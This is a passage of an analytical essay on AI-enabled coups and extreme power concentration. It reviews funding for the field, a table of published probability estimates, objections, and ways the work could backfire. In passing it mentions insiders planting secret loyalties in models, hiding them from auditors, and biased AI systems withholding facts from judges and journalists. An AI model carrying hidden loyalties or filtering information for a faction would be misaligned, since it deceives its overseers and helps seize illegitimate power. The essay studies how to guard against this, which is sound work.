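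A commenter on Hadshar's forum post, who works for the funder Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), considers this risk at least as great as the risk of AI takeover. The commenter hoped ten times as many people would be working on it by 2027, but expected "rough going" for the first 50. These figures suggest the field is about as large as 80,000 Hours describes.

Many more people work to protect democracy in general. In 2024, 80,000 Hours estimated that think tanks and research institutes spend $10 million to $100 million a year on this work, and it considered also counting part of NATO's military budget of almost $1.2 trillion. It concluded that these institutions were paying almost no attention to how technology could lead to permanent rule. Even if that is true, strengthening courts and legislatures would help protect against an AI-enabled coup, whether or not that was the aim. If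 a tenth of the higher estimate went to work that helped in this way, it would add $10 million a year to the relevant spending.

That is more than twice the maximum budget of the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which is almost certainly the $4 million round that 80,000 Hours mentions. According to its page *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the institute offered up to $4 million, expected to award at least $1 million, and chose 13 projects. If it stayed within the $4 million limit, the average grant was at most about $308,000.

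Some of the projects address extreme power concentration directly. For example, Formation Research will try to forecast different kinds of lock-in, and another project will review laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance. Others are less closely related, such as a system that would let publishers charge AI companies for using their data. The total therefore overstates what the programme spent on preventing coups and permanent rule.

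Longview Philanthropy's typical grants for 2026 go up to $2 million a year. Two one-year grants of that size would equal the Future of Life Institute's maximum for its whole programme. Longview also offered separate funding for people who wanted to move into the field, including academics who needed time away from teaching. If Longview makes many large awards, the field may soon be short of good researchers rather than money.

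All these figures come from organisations with a stake in the field. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on dangers from technology, and both funders want more people to apply for grants. 80,000 Hours also relies heavily on a small group of researchers. The profile directs readers who want to work on the problem to a form run by Forethought, where Hadshar works. MacAskill, whose work on lock-in supports part of the case, co-founded 80,000 Hours. Agreement between these organisations should therefore not count as several independent judgements, though none of this shows that the field exaggerates the problem.

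### The published probabilities

Few people have quantified the danger. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus disagreed with the 2024 article because he thought autocracies might protect one another instead of uniting against a totalitarian superpower. He estimated that autocracies produce 20% to 25% of world output, and he thought a group of them might keep a similar share of the future. He gave perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would hold a significant part of the universe indefinitely and cause enormous suffering, though he had not thought much about the figure.

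| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government that lasts at least a thousand years | Begins within a thousand years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | A totalitarian regime defeats its rivals and entrenches itself | About a century | 0.3% |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently holds a significant part of the universe | No limit | Perhaps over 1% |
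| Davidson | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | Not stated | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation despite safeguards | Five years | Over 10% |

The estimates differ mainly because they describe different events. The coup Davidson describes could stay within one country or collapse within a few years. Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% a century if spread evenly over ten centuries, which is close to the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours. That agreement is weak evidence, because the 80,000 Hours article cites Caplan and both figures are guesses.

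The 0.3% figure is also unstable. Althaus quoted the article's original estimate as 1 in 30,000, about ninety times lower than the current one. 80,000 Hours revised the article after feedback from readers. Doubling each of the three numbers in the current calculation would give 2.5%, and halving each would give 0.04%.

A simulation posted on an online forum in 2026 was much more alarming. Its author gave a 55% to 65% chance that, within 20 years, ten or fewer organisations would hold more than 60% of the world's effective economic power and could not be removed democratically. In the simulation, AI companies gain power as they replace workers, while the public takes about 18 months to notice and legislators take another two and a half years to act. Lobbying then weakens whatever laws they pass. The author concluded that the opportunity to intervene would end around 2027.

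The 60% threshold and the strength of lobbying are assumptions, as the author acknowledges. The simulation also assumes that a small lead in AI keeps growing, which does not follow from exponential progress. The main forecast is above 50%, and the other outcomes in the post, such as competing autocracies and successful reform, add up to about 50%, so the total exceeds 100% unless some of the outcomes overlap. The simulation is useful for showing how delays could compound, but it gives little reason to accept a forecast that high.

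Researchers can check forecasts about early steps toward a thousand-year regime, but not forecasts about the regime itself. 80,000 Hours reports that users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Either event would make several routes to an AI-enabled coup more plausible and give researchers better evidence for revising their estimates.

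### Would one dominant actor make AI safer?

Concentrating power would have serious advantages. A single AI developer without competitors could spend longer on safety. A country that held all the power would have no rival great power to fight, and if only one organisation had dangerous AI, fewer people could use it to design a biological weapon. Experts in the Delphi study gave competition between developers and dangerous AI capabilities the joint highest average severity of any risk.

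But these benefits would come only after somebody had won. Before then, each developer or government would have more to lose by coming second, so it might take greater risks with safety or attack a rival. 80,000 Hours also argues that regulation, international agreements and better alignment techniques could reduce the other dangers without a dictatorship. It is unsure whether power concentration would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall.

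Individual safeguards can involve the same trade-off. Strong security at an AI company slows the spread of its technology, which concentrates power a little. But strong security also makes it harder for an insider or a spy to plant a secret loyalty in its models, and 80,000 Hours thinks that it spreads power overall. Longview asks applicants to consider whether their projects could worsen other extreme risks, including the risk from power-seeking AI.

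### Power that stays dispersed, or can't be stopped

Power might never become extremely concentrated. AI progress could reach a ceiling, or automated research might speed it up only slightly, so no developer would get far ahead. Developers might also fear that their systems were misaligned and use them less. Existing laws and elections could then deal with the remaining problems. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving.

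The evidence up to late 2026 partly supports this objection. Several companies have strong models, downloadable models are only months behind, and employment has not collapsed. But AI has kept improving, and Hadshar doubts that checks and balances designed for human speeds would work if enormous AI workforces could act much faster. The 2024 article also argues that estimates of the risk are low partly because people expect others to resist, so a low estimate would be too low if everyone took it as a reason to do nothing.

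The opposite objection is that the forces behind concentration of power are too strong for anyone to stop. If one developer pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion, its leaders might be able to decide what happened next. Most powerful people would lose from this too, so 80,000 Hours sees reason to hope that they will cooperate to prevent it. Hadshar is less hopeful that they will recognise the danger in time. She expects events to move so fast that even judges and journalists will need AI to decide what deserves their attention, and biased systems could keep important facts from them.

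Both objections can be partly right. Suppose that, whatever researchers do, power stays dispersed in 40% of possible futures and becomes extremely concentrated in another 40%. In the remaining 20%, it becomes concentrated only if nobody prevents it. Without further work, the chance of concentration is 60%. A programme that prevented it in a tenth of the remaining futures would reduce that chance to 58%. These numbers are invented, but a reduction of two percentage points would be a large achievement for a few dozen people. If either objection were completely right, the work could not change the outcome in any future.

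### Could the work backfire?

Publicity about AI-enabled coups could give ideas to the people it is meant to stop. It might also prompt leaders to try to seize power because they fear that their rivals will do so first. Because of these dangers, 80,000 Hours suggests that anyone without good judgement, or good advisers, should work on something else.

The harm from publicity probably depends on how detailed it is. Rulers have always known the value of an obedient army, so they would learn little from a general warning but much more from a description of how to hide a loyalty from auditors. 80,000 Hours therefore favours work on audits and transparency over detailed accounts of how a plot might succeed. Complete silence would also be dangerous, because legislators cannot write laws against a threat that nobody has explained to them.

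Longview excludes partisan proposals and work intended to influence elections. It also asks applicants how others could misuse or politicise their results. This matters because safeguards against an elected leader will not last if half the country regards them as an attack on its own party.

A measure that restrains one powerful group can strengthen another. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of a well-intentioned company that secretly keeps the ability to switch off its AI in case a government uses the AI to seize power. An audit that finds and removes this feature would also remove a check on the government. Tools that help citizens organise could also help people plan a coup.

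Secret control by a company is nevertheless a poor defence against tyranny. The public could not know whether the company would use it only against a coup, and a later chief executive could have different intentions. Open legal limits on government AI would serve the same purpose without requiring anyone to trust the company. But if only the executive branch could inspect companies' models, it would gain power over those companies without accepting any new limits itself.

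In her forum post, Hadshar suggests that transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much compute, could help with several kinds of power concentration. It could expose a company keeping its best systems for its leaders, or a president building a private AI staff.
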